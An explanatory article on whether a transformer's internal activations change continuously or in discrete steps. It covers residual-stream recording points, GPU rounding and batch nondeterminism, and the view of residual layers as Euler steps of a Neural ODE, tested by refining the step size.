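# Whether a Trained Model's Internal State Changes Continuously or in Steps, and What Recording It at Selected Points Can Miss

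## What a model's internal state is and where it is recorded

The internal state of a neural network is the set of numbers, called activations, that it computes while processing an input. Activations differ from one input to the next, unlike the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed when the finished model is used. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network arrives at its output, depends heavily on recording activations at chosen places and analysing them.

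How much a record made at selected points leaves out depends on the process being recorded. Someone who checks a thermometer once an hour misses the temperatures in between, but a list of the scores after each goal in a football match misses nothing, because there is no score between 1–0 and 2–0. People disagree about whether the state of a trained network is more like the temperature or the score, and they often mean different things by "continuous". The dispute is mostly about the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the transformer as the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

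### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each entry, and begins by looking up the vector for every token in the input. Krishnamurthy reports that each vector in Meta's Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers.

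The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token alone. If h₀ stands for the looked-up vectors and hₗ for the state after layer l, one layer does this:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The middle term h′ₗ is itself a state, the one after attention has made its change and before the MLP has made its own. Barez and colleagues give the equations in this form. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, gives the same equations with different letters. Both surveys leave out normalisation, which rescales the vectors to control their size.

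*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) stresses that each sublayer always adds its output to the state rather than replacing it. The state after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of forty sublayers. Researchers call the running total for each token its residual stream. The surveys trace this view of a transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

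Attention uses several units called heads, which work in parallel. For every token, each head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted sum of the values. Another matrix converts the sum into an update for the residual stream. The MLP expands one token's vector into a much longer list of values called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original length. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the components of a transformer can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

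After the last layer, another matrix (the unembedding) turns the last token's final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. In Krishnamurthy's toy example, the input is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three entries. Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of about 66, 24 and 10 percent. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass.

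### Depth and token position

The state thus changes both with depth in the stack of layers and with the token's position in the text. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), which applies chaos theory to language models, calls the path of one token's state through the layers a "vertical" trajectory. It calls the path of the newest token's state at a fixed layer, from one generation step to the next, a "horizontal" trajectory. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule of change differs at each step of the vertical trajectory, whereas the horizontal trajectory comes from applying the same network repeatedly.

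Later tokens cannot alter the states of earlier ones, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. During generation, a model can therefore compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, filling the cache at every layer. It then generates one token at a time, adding each token's keys and values to the cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that earlier queries need not be stored, because each step uses only the current token's query.

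The formula in *Context Compaction for World Models* gives a key-value cache of about 262 million numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens, in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Many current models use variants of attention that shrink the cache. The cache leaves out the MLP neuron activations of earlier tokens. It also leaves out their residual streams, except in so far as the keys and values derive from them. Each layer's keys and values come from the state that enters the layer, so the state that leaves the last layer is not cached. That state affects the next step only through the token that the program draws. Krishnamurthy treats the cache as the model's state during generation, with the next cache determined entirely by the current cache and the newly drawn token.

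### Three senses of "continuous"

People who call a network continuous may be talking about its values. An activation can be 0.731 or 0.732, whereas there is no token between "cat" and "car". A computer rounds every activation to a limited number of digits, so activations actually change in very small steps. This rounding can matter. Jaca and colleagues cite work in which tiny numerical differences on graphics chips led to different generated text.

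They may instead mean that the output varies smoothly with the input, so that a slight change to one of the token vectors shifts the final probabilities slightly. Interpretability researchers rely on this whenever they compute gradients, the rates at which an output changes as some internal number changes. The output does not vary smoothly everywhere, because some common nonlinear functions have corners, and models that send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs can switch abruptly from one to another. Drawing a token is also a jump. Smooth changes can still be rapid. When Jaca and colleagues perturbed the starting vectors by small amounts, they saw nearby trajectories separate in sudden bursts.

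In the remaining sense, which concerns time, a process is continuous if it has a state at every moment, not just at a series of steps. Jaca and colleagues describe a continuous-time system with an equation of the form dx/dt = F(x), which gives the rate of change at each instant. They describe a discrete-time system with xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), which gives the next state from the present one and nothing in between, and they classify text generation as discrete-time. "Time" here can mean token position or depth, but not the seconds the hardware takes.

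A quantity can be continuous in the senses about values and smoothness without being continuous in time. Suppose a bank multiplies an account's balance by 1.0001 every midnight and keeps all the fractions of a penny. A balance of 1,000 becomes 1,000.10 and then 1,000.20001. The values are finely graded, and tomorrow's balance varies smoothly with today's, so a penny more tonight means very slightly more than a penny extra tomorrow. But the balance doesn't change between midnights, and the bank's rule doesn't define an update for half a day. A smooth curve drawn through the midnight figures would give a value for noon, but the bank never computed that value.

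The same is true of a transformer, with layers in place of days. Its activations are decimal numbers and its gradients exist, but neither fact settles whether it has a state halfway between two computed ones.

### Where researchers read the state

A recording point is a layer and a token position at which a researcher stores activations. Researchers can choose from several places within a layer. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the annotated source code of a software library for recording activations, gives these places short names that many papers use.

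| Place | Name | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Before a layer | resid_pre | The residual stream as it enters |
| Between the sublayers | resid_mid | The residual stream after attention, h′ in the equations |
| After a layer | resid_post | The residual stream after the MLP; the next layer's resid_pre |
| Sublayer outputs | attn_out, mlp_out | The two updates on their own, before the addition |
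| Inside attention | q, k, v, pattern, z | Queries, keys, values, the attention weights, and each head's weighted sum of values |
| Inside the MLP | pre, post | The neurons before and after the nonlinear function |

The library can save all of these from a single forward pass, but most analyses start from only a few. Much of the work uses three tools.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activation vector at one recording point. For example, it might predict whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The simplest kind multiplies the vector by learned weights and adds a constant. Barez and colleagues warn that high accuracy shows only that the property can be recovered from the vector, because the later layers may never use it.

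The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network had ended there. This produces a ranking of possible next tokens at that depth. According to Barez and colleagues, the method's weakness is that it assumes the intermediate vector already has the format the unembedding requires.

TransformerLens includes a worked example with a very small eight-layer model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Before the first layer, 4,442 vocabulary entries score higher than "road". Before each of the next seven layers, the count is 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78 and 387, and after the last layer it is 6. The count rises during two stretches, though some of that may come from the lens rather than the model. Someone who recorded only every second layer would have 4,442, 982, 408, 78 and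 6, and would report a steady decline.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It is trained to rebuild the original vector accurately while using few features. According to Zhang and colleagues, an SAE usually has 16 to 128 times as many available features as the vector has entries, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several places within a layer.

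All three tools, in their standard form, take one vector at a time, which is a small part of the computation. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers, so on an input of 1,000 tokens it computes 64,000 sublayer outputs and as many residual-stream states, one after each output is added to the stream. A probe at one layer on the last token reads one of those states. Each further token adds another 64 states.

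The reading contains more than the ratio alone suggests. A residual-stream state is a running total, so the vector after layer 20 contains the sum of everything the forty earlier sublayers added at that position, including information that attention brought in from other tokens. But the individual contributions cannot be recovered from the sum alone. If one sublayer adds a quantity and a later one subtracts it, the vector a probe reads afterwards is the same as if neither had done anything.

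Choosing which states to read is a form of sampling in the engineering sense, which means observing a process at selected points. Language-model researchers also use "sampling" for the random draw of the next token from the model's probabilities, which is better called token sampling. Unlike token sampling, choosing which states to read doesn't affect what the model computes next, only what the observer records. For example, a researcher who records one layer in four is sampling the model's states even if the model always takes the most probable token, which involves no token sampling.

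### Three views of the record

On one view, the internal state exists only at the steps the network computes. The equations define a state only after each sublayer, so a researcher who stored every computed number would have a complete record. A shorter record would lack only some of those numbers.

The opposing view is that the layers are steps along a continuous path. It is based on the two equations' "old state plus a change" form, which they share with Euler's method, a standard way of following a curve in short straight steps. On this view, the computed states would be points on a path that continues between them.

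A more general position is that scientists know every process, including orbits and the weather, only through samples. Records of a network come in steps, but so do records of things that certainly do not move in steps, so the form of the record cannot show whether the network's internal state changes continuously or in steps.

People disagree about whether anything exists between layer 12 and layer 13, or between one token and the next, that a record could miss, and about what would count as evidence. Some hold that only computed steps exist, so the program's own definition decides the question. Others see a path, and will want to measure how evenly the states move from layer to layer and whether finer steps would lead to the same place. A third group holds that samples are all anyone ever has, which makes it doubtful that either test can show what lies behind them. They would also give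 different advice to a researcher who has recorded one state out of 64,000. The first group would read more of the other states, the second would fit a curve through a few of them, and the third would first find out how fast the state changes compared with the spacing of the readings.

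## The view that the state exists only at computed steps

A transformer's program is a finite list of operations, each of which computes new numbers from existing ones. Programmers draw this list as a computation graph, with a point for each operation and an arrow to each later operation that uses its result. People who hold this view say that the graph is the model. It contains a state after layer 7 and a state after layer 8, but nothing in it corresponds to a state after "layer 7.5".

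Someone could still give "layer 7.5" a meaning. It could mean the vector between layer 8's two sublayers, but that vector is already in the graph as a computed step. Which vector it is depends on how the program orders the sublayers. For example, Zhang and colleagues put attention first, while *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on transformer architecture, puts the MLP first. "Layer 7.5" could also mean the average of the states after layers 7 and 8. Anyone can compute that average, but doing so doesn't change layer 9's output, because layer 9's input is the state after layer 8.

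The argument for this view is that nothing later in the model depends on a state between layers. The tokens' states after layer 7, together with layer 8's weights, determine their states after layer 8. If there were a hidden path between the two, its shape would make no difference to any later number in the model. Temperature is different, because the temperature at half past two helps to cause the temperature at three, even if nobody reads the thermometer in between.

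### A generation paused for a day

Suppose a model has written "The dog chased the", the program has just drawn the token "cat", and the server stops before the next forward pass. To resume, the server needs the weights, the key-value cache, the token "cat" and the current state of the random-number generator used for sampling. It might resume after a millisecond, or an engineer might copy everything to disk, switch the machine off and reload it the next day. Either way, the next pass starts from the same numbers and performs the same operations, so it produces the same probabilities. Nothing in its input shows how long the wait was. A pan of cooling water can't be paused like this, because it keeps losing heat during the wait.

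*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running language models with exactly repeatable results. The paper's formal definition of repeatability implies the same view. It requires two requests with the same model, set-up, prompt and starting random state to produce logits that agree to the last bit at every output position. The definition compares only the sequence of outputs and ignores any server step in which the request produced none, so a wait of any length makes no difference. The system also leaves stored keys and values unchanged until it reuses them.

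A pause can also occur inside a forward pass. Engineers often spread a large model over several graphics chips (GPUs), with the early layers on one chip and the later layers on the next, so a token's vector spends some time in transit between two layers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, split the model Mistral Small 3 this way across two and four chips and found that the outputs were the same as on one chip.

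The thought experiment requires the server to keep the cache. A server short of memory may delete it and rebuild it from the text, and the rebuilt numbers can differ in their last digits. Qin and colleagues compared logits computed with a stored cache against logits computed from scratch. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B in the default mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, only 3 of 14 pairs matched exactly. All 14 matched in their own system. The mismatches come from rounding and don't depend on the length of the wait.

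### Looking inside a layer

A layer is a large unit, but what happens inside it also consists of computed steps. Zhang and colleagues write the attention sublayer's output as the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head computes its output with a few matrix multiplications and a softmax. The MLP's output is also a sum, with one term per neuron.

Each matrix multiplication also consists of smaller steps. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a single number in a head's query is the sum of 4,096 products, each multiplying one entry of the token's vector by one weight. According to Cankaya, a circuit in Nvidia's A100 chip takes eight such products at a time, aligns them with the running total on a common scale, cuts off the digits that do not fit, and adds what remains as whole numbers. One instruction does this twice, covering 16 products, so a single chain of 256 instructions could produce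 the whole sum.

For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and seven billion weights, one token's forward pass contains 1,024 heads and roughly seven billion multiplications. The number of multiplications comes from a standard estimate, which Cankaya also uses, of one multiplication and one addition per weight. These arithmetic operations are the smallest steps. A researcher could in principle record the result of each one without changing the calculation, though few would need them all. Some models have a built-in time step or go through hidden iterations before they produce a token, and on this view those are further steps.

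Cankaya's main experiment was a test this view could have failed. He wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding decision a GPU makes. It works through a list of operations and represents nothing between them. For one attention block of the model Qwen3-4B, on an input of 4,000 tokens, he compared about 71 million intermediate numbers with those from the GPU and found no differences. The MLP block also matched exactly, on four types of chip. The list of operations was therefore enough to reproduce every number he compared in these blocks. He tested only Nvidia hardware, and the software does not yet cover models that send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs.

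### Operations with no fixed order

Some computed steps have no fixed order, because the computation graph orders two operations only when one depends, directly or indirectly, on the other's result. The attention heads in a layer all start from the same input and do not use one another's output, so a chip can finish head 5 before head 3 in one run and after it in the next. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP and of the tokens in a prompt, which the model processes in parallel.

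A snapshot of the chip at some microsecond might show 11 attention heads finished and 21 still under way. Another run of the same prompt might show a different 11 finished. On this view, neither snapshot is a state of the model, because the order in which the chip processes the heads is not part of the computation.

If the hardware's timing between steps were part of the model's state, repeated runs should give varying results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a simple check in which a GPU multiplies the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices a thousand times. The GPU's cores work in parallel and are not synchronized with one another, but every result is the same to the last bit.

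### The voltages on the chip

The obvious objection is that a computer is a physical object. When a wire on a chip switches from 0 to 1, its voltage rises through every value in between, so something continuous happens between operations.

Defenders of this view accept that voltages change continuously, but digital circuits are built so that the values in between do not matter. Suppose a circuit works at 0.8 volts, and its logic gates treat anything below 0.3 as a 0 and anything above 0.5 as a 1. A signal that has dropped to 0.7 volts still counts as a 1, and the gate sends out a new signal close to 0.8. Because each gate restores the signal, small errors do not build up. Circuits that store a value accept it only when the clock ticks, after the voltage has had time to settle, so they do not record how the voltage got there. If the voltage is still between the limits when the clock ticks,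 the circuit can store the wrong bit, but it still stores either a 0 or a 1.

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, described digital computers as discrete-state machines that can mimic any other discrete-state machine. If exact voltages affected a language model's results, running the model on a different machine would change them. Cankaya found that different physical A100 cards gave identical outputs, although no two chips are electrically identical. His software also matched the GPU while running on a processor with quite different circuits.

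The reply applies only to digital hardware. On an analogue chip, a voltage or current can represent a number, so electrical noise changes the number. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that researchers have trained language models to tolerate such noise. The equations might be the same on an analogue chip, but it would no longer be true that nothing between the steps affects the result.

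### When the order of additions matters

Rounding is harder to deal with, because it can make a total depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

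The number formats computers use keep more digits but behave the same way. Thinking Machines took four numbers of very different sizes and their negatives, which should add up to exactly zero. Summing the eight in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

Servers may vary the order of addition to keep all of a chip's cores busy. They process requests from several users together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up the work according to the batch's size. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may divide a sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of someone's logits. Cankaya found that this effect depended only on the number of other requests, never on their content.

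Thinking Machines measured how this affects text. It asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model always took the most probable token, so sampling added no randomness. It still produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with an improved version of them.

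Small differences matter most in long answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again without token sampling. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-weight reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero. At one point where two answers diverged, the model had assigned probabilities of 49.75 percent to "know" and 43.91 percent to "have" in one set-up, and 46.64 and 46.65 percent in the other.

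The two groups disagree about the cause, and their disagreement bears on whether physical time is part of the computation. Yuan and colleagues write that the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order of additions, so the chip's moment-to-moment timing would affect the result. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper as an explanation that misses the main cause. It argues that ordinary inference (running a trained language model) almost never uses operations whose result depends on which core finishes first, and that the batch size varies instead. Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups differ in hardware or batch size, so their measurements fit either account.

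Repeated runs under fixed conditions can distinguish the two, and they support Thinking Machines. Except with one kind of kernel, Cankaya got bitwise identical results whenever he fixed the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model make 32,640 next-token predictions one text at a time, repeated the run, and then had it make the same predictions with 32 texts in a batch. Repeating the run changed nothing, but batching changed the most probable token 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision, and never in a 32-bit format.

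Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the kernels added in the same order in all three. For texts of 384 tokens, more than half the predictions shifted slightly in a batch of 8, and none did in a batch of 32. At 512 tokens, none shifted at any batch size they tried. Random electrical noise is unlikely to disappear at particular text lengths, so these results support their description of the differences as a small set of arithmetic paths.

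Engineers can now remove much of this variation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes kernels that make a token's output independent of its batch, with little loss of speed. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the standard kernels and holds the shape of the batch constant, because most standard kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the shape doesn't change. But when Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of two widely used programs on Gemma 3 4B, they found mismatches in every kind of test they ran, while their own system had none.

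### What rounding concedes

Given these results, defenders of the view have to specify which list of operations they mean. The equations for a layer treat activations as exact numbers, so the order of addition makes no difference and all 1,000 answers about Feynman should have been the same. To account for the actual answers, the list has to describe a particular program running on a particular kind of chip, including the batch size at each forward pass.

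Even the number of steps can differ between versions of a program. Cankaya found that a compiler, which translates source code into chip instructions, had merged a multiplication and an addition inside attention into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The source code computes the product separately, but the chip never produces it as a separate rounded number. A researcher who reruns a user's prompt by itself to record the activations may also get slightly different numbers from those behind the original answer. The difference is usually harmless, but when the top two tokens are nearly tied, the researcher may be studying a run that gives a different answer.

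In some kernels, physical order is part of the computation because each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it is ready, and the timing of these additions affects the result. Cankaya traced varying outputs from one compressed version of the model Qwen3 8B to such a kernel, and the outputs stopped varying when he used another kernel. The order in which subtotals arrive can depend on memory delays and the chip's temperature, which are continuous quantities.

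Heat and delay vary continuously, but they can only change which addition comes first. Each addition still takes stored numbers and produces another stored number, and a log of the order would make the run repeatable. Implementation details can therefore alter what a model writes, but only through discrete operations, and none of the measurements is evidence of a state between operations.

### Existence and explanation

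The view settles what exists in a digital computer running a transformer, but not which description best explains the model. A full log of the Feynman runs would contain every operation but would poorly explain why eight of them produced "New York City". A better explanation would be that two continuations were nearly tied and rounding determined which one the model produced, though this omits almost everything in the log.

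A description can be useful even when it refers to things that do not exist. For the bank account whose balance changes only at midnight, a smooth exponential curve is still a good way to describe growth. With an opening balance of 1,000, the curve gives 1,037.174 after 365 nights, while the bank's own rule gives 1,037.172.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that researchers have to judge methods such as the logit lens by their results, because the architecture cannot show that they work. People sometimes justify these methods by the additive form of the residual stream. But if a researcher adds a vector at one layer, the later sublayers respond to it nonlinearly, so the final state is not simply the old one plus that vector. The same standard applies to a smooth path through the layers. Neither the lack of a state at layer 7.5 nor the additive form of the layers shows how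 well the path would predict the computed states.

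## The view that layers are steps along a continuous path

People who see layers as steps along a continuous path can accept that no computer ever produces a state at layer 7.5. A program that simulates a planet's orbit also produces positions only at separate moments, but they lie close to a continuous orbit. If a network's states lie close to a path in the same way, the mathematics of continuous motion should apply to them.

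### From residual layers to differential equations

Such a path would satisfy a differential equation, dx/ds = f(x), where f gives the rate at which the state x changes and s is a depth that runs continuously from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. If f is reasonably smooth, the equation and a starting state determine the state at every depth. Mathematicians call this mapping from starting states to later states a flow.

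Computers usually cannot solve these equations exactly, so they take steps. Euler's method, which dates from 1768, works out the current rate of change, treats it as constant for a short step of size Δs, and adds the resulting change:

x(s + Δs) ≈ x(s) + Δs · f(x(s))

With a step size of 1, this becomes xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ), which has the same form as a layer's update. Residual networks (ResNets), a family of image-recognition models, made this kind of layer popular in 2016, and transformers use it too.

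Mathematicians had pointed out the resemblance by 2017. In 2018, Chen and colleagues turned it into a new kind of model in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. A Neural ODE replaces the fixed list of layers with a network that computes the rate of change f and a program, called a solver, that follows this rate from input to output and can adjust its own step sizes. *DiffEqFlux.jl* (2019), a paper on a software library for such models, describes very deep residual networks as approximating an infinitely deep model in which each layer makes a vanishingly small change.

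A transformer layer doesn't quite fit this description, because the MLP acts on a state that attention has already changed. Numerical analysts use a similar method, called splitting, when a rate of change is the sum of two parts. They make the two changes in turn, which gives nearly the same result as making them together if the steps are small.

Attention also makes tokens affect one another. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) credits Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) with extending the continuous reading to attention by treating tokens as interacting particles that cluster as depth increases. In a toy version, two tokens have states that are single numbers, 0 and 1, and attention pulls each towards their average, 0.5, at a rate equal to its distance from that average. The gap between them, x, then shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so dx/ds = −x,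 where s is depth. After one unit of depth, about 37 percent of the gap remains.

In the particle picture, the tokens follow a flow only as a whole set, because each token's rate of change depends on the states of the others.

### What a flow would offer

One attraction of this view is that researchers could describe how fast a state moves. Damirchi and colleagues define velocity as the length of the difference between one layer's state and the next, and acceleration as the change in velocity from layer to layer. They measure curvature from the angle between successive differences. They found that these quantities did not consistently predict whether a language model's reasoning was valid. The quantities use only the states computed at each layer, so they can be calculated whether or not a continuous path connects those states.

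The theory of flows also covers stability, or whether small differences between states grow or shrink. Under dx/ds = −x, two states that start 0.1 apart are only 0.037 apart after one unit of depth. If a researcher knew that a network behaved like this, she could predict that small changes to an early state would hardly affect the output.

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby paths approach, such as 0 in the same equation. Applying the idea to a transformer takes some care, because attractors describe what happens eventually under a fixed rule, whereas a transformer uses different weights at each layer and stops after a few dozen layers. A point that attracts states at layer 10 may not do so at layer 11.

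Even a model that does follow a flow may not have the same attractors as the system it was trained on. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020, later renamed *ResNet After All?*), Ott, Hennig and colleagues simulated a particle moving with friction through a landscape with three valleys. They trained a Neural ODE to predict from the particle's starting position and speed which valley it would end in. The true equation has an attractor in each valley, but the trained model had none and instead pushed particles from different classes towards different regions. Many flows can sort the particles accurately, so training need not find the true one.

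A more practical attraction is that a flow can run backwards. During training, a computer normally keeps the activations from every layer, which can take far more memory than the weights. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives the example of a 152-layer ResNet that needs about 22 gigabytes to process 128 images during training, although its weights take only about 220 megabytes. If the layers followed a flow, the computer could discard the earlier activations and recover them by stepping back from the last layer.

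Sander and colleagues tried this with residual networks. It failed in a 23-block stage of a 101-layer ResNet trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but worked in much deeper networks. Their analysis shows that stepping back requires only that each update be small and not too sensitive to the state. Neighbouring layers can meet these conditions and still do quite different things, so recovering old states is not evidence that those states lie on a smooth path.

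### Why the form proves nothing

Damirchi and colleagues call the residual update mathematically equivalent to an Euler step, and infer that researchers can analyse the layers as a continuous trajectory. The formula alone cannot support this inference, because it fits any sequence. For example, the digits of a telephone number that begins 7, 2, 9 fit it, since 2 = 7 + (−5) and 9 = 2 + 7. A layer with no residual connection, which replaces x with some unrelated g(x), fits it too, because replacing x with g(x) is the same as adding g(x) − x to x.

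*Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues, 2020) points out that many solvers more accurate than Euler's method also compute the next state as the current state plus the step size times some quantity. So even if a network follows a flow, the formula does not show that it uses Euler's method.

They also point out that training a network reverses the usual order of work. A scientist simulating an orbit starts with a known equation and chooses steps to approximate it. Someone training a network starts with steps and adjusts them to fit the data, so there may be no equation that the steps approximate.

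What gives the claim content is that smaller steps should leave the result nearly unchanged. Checking this is the step-refinement test. Here is how Euler's method does on dx/ds = −x, starting from 1 and covering one unit of depth, where the exact answer is 0.368:

| Number of Euler steps | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.009 |

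Going from ten steps to twenty changes the result by only about 0.01, so a ten-layer network that computed these steps would approximate the flow fairly well. A one-layer network would have the same form, x + (−x), but splitting its single step in two would change its output from 0 to 0.25.

According to Queiruga and colleagues, a real solver's error must shrink to zero as the steps get smaller, at the rate expected for its method. Euler's error should roughly halve when the step size halves, as it does in the last two rows. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, or RK4, evaluates f four times per step and combines the results. Its error should fall about sixteenfold when the step size halves. On this equation, a single RK4 step gives 0.375, closer to the exact answer than the result of twenty Euler steps.

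### The gap between a network and its equation

This test is harder to apply to a network with different weights at every layer than to the toy equation. A step that starts halfway between layers 7 and 8 requires weights at that point, but the network has none there, so someone has to choose them.

Sander and colleagues worked with residual networks of the form

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) · f(xₙ, θₙ)

where N is the number of layers and θₙ stands for the weights of layer n. Ordinary residual networks lack the factor 1/N, which makes each layer an Euler step of size 1/N. Adding it hardly affected a 101-layer ResNet. Its accuracy was 95.5 percent with or without the factor on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and went from 77.8 to 77.9 percent on ImageNet.

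They then considered any smooth rate of change φ(x, s) that agrees with the network's own updates at the depths where it has layers. Between two layers, one can blend their outputs or blend their weights. The resulting equation has an exact path x(s), and the state after layer n differs from it by at most

C · (e^L − 1) / (2NL)

L measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the state. C is the largest acceleration the equation can produce in the region the path occupies, and it depends on both how the state moves and how much neighbouring layers differ. For dx/ds = −x with ten steps, L and C are both 1, so the formula gives 0.086, well above the actual error of 0.019. In some simple cases the error equals the bound, so no tighter bound holds in general.

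Adding layers may not make the error vanish, even though N is in the denominator, because C can grow with N. If neighbouring layers do unrelated things, the blended rate of change has to change from one layer's value to the next's within a depth of only 1/N. C then grows in proportion to N, which cancels the benefit of the extra layers. Sander and colleagues therefore need the layers to vary smoothly with depth to guarantee that a deep network is close to its equation.

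The bound also grows very quickly with L. For 32 layers and a C of 1, it is 0.027 when L is 1, but 34 when L is 10. A bound of 34 would be too loose to show whether the network stays close to the path or strays far from it.

Sander and colleagues illustrate the need for smoothness with a network whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 from layer to layer. Each layer squares its weight, divides by the number of layers and adds the result to the state. The square is always 1, so a network that starts at 0 ends at 1, whatever its depth. To get an equation for a continuous path, they interpolate linearly between the weights of neighbouring layers, so the weight slides from 1 through 0 to −1 and back. Its square then averages 1/3, and the path ends at 1/3 instead of 1. Adding layers does not close this gap, because the weight still slides all the way between 1 and −1 from each layer to the next.

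The mismatch depends on blending the weights, however. If someone blends the outputs instead, every output is the same, so the equation becomes dx/ds = 1 and its path ends at 1, as the network does. The network therefore follows a smooth path, a straight line, but blending the weights gives the wrong one. The claim that layers are steps along a path is incomplete without an account of what lies between the layers.

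### Paths that cross

Under a flow, two different paths can never reach the same state at the same depth. If they did, the equation would give them the same states at every other depth, so they would be the same path. When the state is a single number, it follows that the larger of two inputs must lead to the larger output.

A residual network can reverse the order of two numbers, which no continuous flow on a single number can do. For example, the layer x + (−2x) does this in one step by turning 1 into −1 and 2 into −2. Sander and colleagues trained one 300-layer residual network to turn x into x²/2 and another to turn x into −x²/2. For positive inputs, x²/2 keeps the order and −x²/2 reverses it. The paths in the network that learned x²/2 were smooth and stayed apart, while those in the other network were jagged and crossed. Having 300 layers allows very small steps, but the paths still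 had to cross to reverse the order.

The restriction holds only for paths in the same space. Two states that cannot swap places when each is a single number can pass around each other if each has a second number, as cars can on a wider road. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, paths rarely meet by chance, so finding no crossings in a language model would be weak evidence for a flow.

Paths that appear to cross in a two-dimensional plot can also be far apart in the full space. If a token has the same vector at the same layer in two texts but then moves in different directions, the other tokens could explain the difference. This divergence would contradict a flow for single tokens, but not one for the whole text.

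### Refining the steps of trained networks

Neural ODEs should be the networks most likely to pass the step-refinement test, because they are built around a differential equation. Ott and colleagues trained small ones on four tasks: the particle in three valleys, classifying points on concentric spheres, MNIST (handwritten digits), and CIFAR-10. They trained each model with a fixed step size, then tested it with steps from half to twice that size and with more accurate solvers.

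Models trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply when a finer solver replaced the original. Below a critical step size, switching to any solver at least as accurate as the one used in training made no clear difference. The critical size varied with the task, corresponding to about 9 to 16 evaluations of f by the solver for the digits, 17 to 33 for CIFAR-10, and 65 to 129 for the two-dimensional version of the spheres.

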